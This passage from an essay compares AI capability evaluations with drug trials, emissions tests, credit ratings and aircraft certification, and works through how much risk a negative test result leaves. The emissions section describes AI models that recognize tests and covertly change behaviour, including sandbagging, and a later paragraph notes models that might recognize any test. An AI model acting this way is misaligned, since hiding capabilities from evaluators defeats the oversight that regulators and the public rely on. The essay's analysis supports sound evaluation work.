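This access has limits. Carpenter and Ezell note that a sponsor may have trial records the regulator lacks. Merck, for example, did not send the FDA its most worrying analysis of deaths among patients taking rofecoxib. Oversight also weakens after approval. Companies promised 85 further studies of drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed 26 of them.

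AI law currently requires much less. In the European Union, developers can voluntarily sign a Code of Practice, and regulators presume that those who follow it comply with the AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, the Code requires outside evaluations if the developer can find qualified evaluators, and involves some private disclosure to the regulator. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

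A 2023 US executive order required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Neither rule routinely gives a regulator anything like the individual patient records from a drug trial.

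Outsiders have fewer ways to catch a mistaken negative finding from an AI developer than from a drug company. Critics of rofecoxib and paroxetine could eventually use the companies' records, but outside evaluators of AI models depend on the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks to test a model, and often get only days.

### Arguments over an "FDA for AI"

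Gary Marcus, the critic of OpenAI's GPT-4 study, told Congress in 2023 that AI needed regulation like the FDA's. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the FDA's approach suits AI yet. A regulator has to know what it is approving, but customers can retrain an AI model or give it new tools. An unreleased model may also be dangerous if someone steals it, whereas an abandoned drug harms nobody. Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are that AI's risks are not well defined and that rigorous tests are difficult to enforce.

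They don't consider these obstacles permanent. In 1906, the United States gave its government the power to remove harmful drugs from sale, but it didn't require review before sale until the 1930s or proof of effectiveness until 1962. Tests for AI could mature too, though a catastrophe might happen first.

Most of these objections concern licensing, so a reader can accept them and still expect a company to search less hard for dangers than for benefits. But the objection that AI products keep changing also weakens a developer's finding that a system lacks a dangerous capability. A drug trial remains relevant as long as doctors prescribe the drug to similar patients, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate assessment of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

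*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, defends the comparison. The physician roughly estimates that quality and safety work accounts for 50% to 90% of the cost of developing a drug, but only a few percent of the cost of developing an AI model. The physician concedes that drug trials were not designed to test for deliberate misuse. They test whether a product harms the people who take it.

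The essay proposes testing for misuse on the scale of a large drug trial. About 3,000 well-funded groups would have to try and fail to get dangerous help from a model before testers could be 95% confident that fewer than one such group in 1,000 could succeed. The same 3/*n* rule applies to surgeons with no deaths. At $1 million per group, the test would cost $3 billion.

Even this enormous test could leave a large risk, because a single success may be enough for a catastrophe. The physician assumes that about 1,000 such groups exist. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and all of them tried, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would succeed. Not all of them would try, as the essay points out, but the calculation shows why a rate acceptable for a drug's side effect may not be acceptable here.

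In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose borrowing a different part of drug regulation, the reporting of adverse events after a product goes on sale. They argue that many of AI's risks appear only in use, and that developers know much more about them than regulators do. Reporting would be mandatory for a narrow class of severe events and voluntary for the rest. This should work well for accidents and repeated failures. It is less suited to deliberate misuse, since attackers won't report themselves, and for the worst harms the first report would come too late.

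### Emissions tests and credit ratings

Car emissions tests may be as good a comparison as drug trials. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software, legally termed a "defeat device", that recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road.

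Ferrara applies the term to AI models that meet three conditions. Some feature of the input must distinguish a test from ordinary use, the model must change its behaviour in a concealed way, and the change must produce a more favourable test result. Sandbagging qualifies because the favourable result is a low score. A model that openly refuses a dangerous request does not qualify because its behaviour is not concealed.

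Volkswagen's engineers built their defeat device deliberately, but one may also develop without anyone intending it. *AI Deception* (2023) describes an experiment in which a safety test was meant to eliminate simulated organisms that replicated fast. Instead, the organisms evolved to replicate slowly during the test. Ferrara argues that ordinary training can have a similar effect on AI models and attributes 19 of his 30 cases to training rather than deliberate design. He selected and classified the cases himself, and only 12 involve a model that performed below its ability or held back answers, so they don't show how common sandbagging is.

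The emissions comparison can account for models recognizing that they are being tested, which the drug comparison cannot, but it fits AI less well in other ways. An emissions test measures known pollutants against a fixed limit, and inspectors can check the result by driving the car. Nobody can safely wait for a pandemic to find out whether a model would help cause one. Most of the weaknesses in developers' reports, such as small samples and missing descriptions of elicitation, can also arise without any equivalent of a defeat device.

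Credit ratings are a closer comparison for outside evaluators. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes how rating agencies began by informing investors, but in the 1970s started charging the companies whose debt they rated. US regulators relied on the ratings without directly supervising the agencies. An official inquiry later blamed the agencies for their part in the mortgage collapse that led to the 2008 financial crisis.

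AI developers could likewise choose lenient evaluators. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes reducing this danger by having someone other than the developer select them. Evaluators who take no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators who need access to a company's next model may soften their criticism of the current one. They suggest that insurers or an industry levy could pay for evaluations, but acknowledge there is little evidence on which arrangement works best.

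However, developers mostly test their own models, so aircraft certification is a better warning than credit ratings. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure from management.

Drug trials are still the closest comparison for most negative findings, because they show how design, measurement and reporting can each hide a danger even if nobody cheats. Emissions tests are a better comparison when a model may recognize that it is being tested, and credit ratings are better when the developer chooses or pays the evaluator.

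### How much risk a negative result leaves

The value of a negative result depends on how likely the danger was before the test and how often the test would catch it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new models have a dangerous capability. If the test wrongly flags 5% of the 800 harmless models, it clears the other 760. The table shows how much risk remains after a negative result.

| Dangerous models the test catches (invented data) | Dangerous models it clears | Harmless models it clears | Risk after a negative result |
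|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 760 | 20 of 780 (about 3%) |
| 50% | 100 | 760 | 100 of 860 (about 12%) |
| 20% | 160 | 760 | 160 of 920 (about 17%) |

The best of these tests reduces the risk from 20% to about 3%, and the worst hardly changes it. After any of the three, the developer would write the same sentence in its model report, that it found no dangerous capability.

False alarms matter much less. If the test that catches 90% of dangerous models gave false alarms for 30% of harmless models instead of 5%, the remaining risk would still be only about 3%. A strict significance threshold, like the one in OpenAI's GPT-4 study, is therefore usually a bad choice for a safety test, although false alarms are harmful if they delay useful models.

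The risk that remains after a negative result also depends on the starting risk. For a model that differs little from a safe predecessor, 5% might be a more reasonable starting guess than 20%. A negative result would then lower the risk to about 0.6% if the test catches 90% of dangerous models, and to about 3% if it catches half. For a model far more capable than any before it, the starting risk might be 50%, and negative results on the same two tests would lower it to about 10% and 34%.

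A second test helps only if it can catch dangerous models that the first one missed. Suppose each test catches half of all dangerous models. If their misses are independent, passing both reduces the risk to about 6%. But if both tests miss the same models, perhaps because those models recognize any test, the risk stays at about 12%, the same as after the first test. A report that lists ten similar benchmarks may therefore contain much less evidence than it seems to.

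The result also depends on how the developer interprets alarms. If the developer explains away one alarm in three, a test that detects 90% of dangerous models identifies only 60% of them in practice, and the remaining risk rises from 3% to about 9%.

The most important number in this calculation, the share of dangerous models that a test catches, is also the hardest to estimate, because developers don't have many models known to be dangerous on which to try their tests. They could estimate it roughly by training a model to hide a harmless skill, then asking testers to find the skill without telling them what it is. If the testers failed, that would be a clear warning that they could also miss a dangerous capability, though finding the harmless skill wouldn't prove that they could find a dangerous one.
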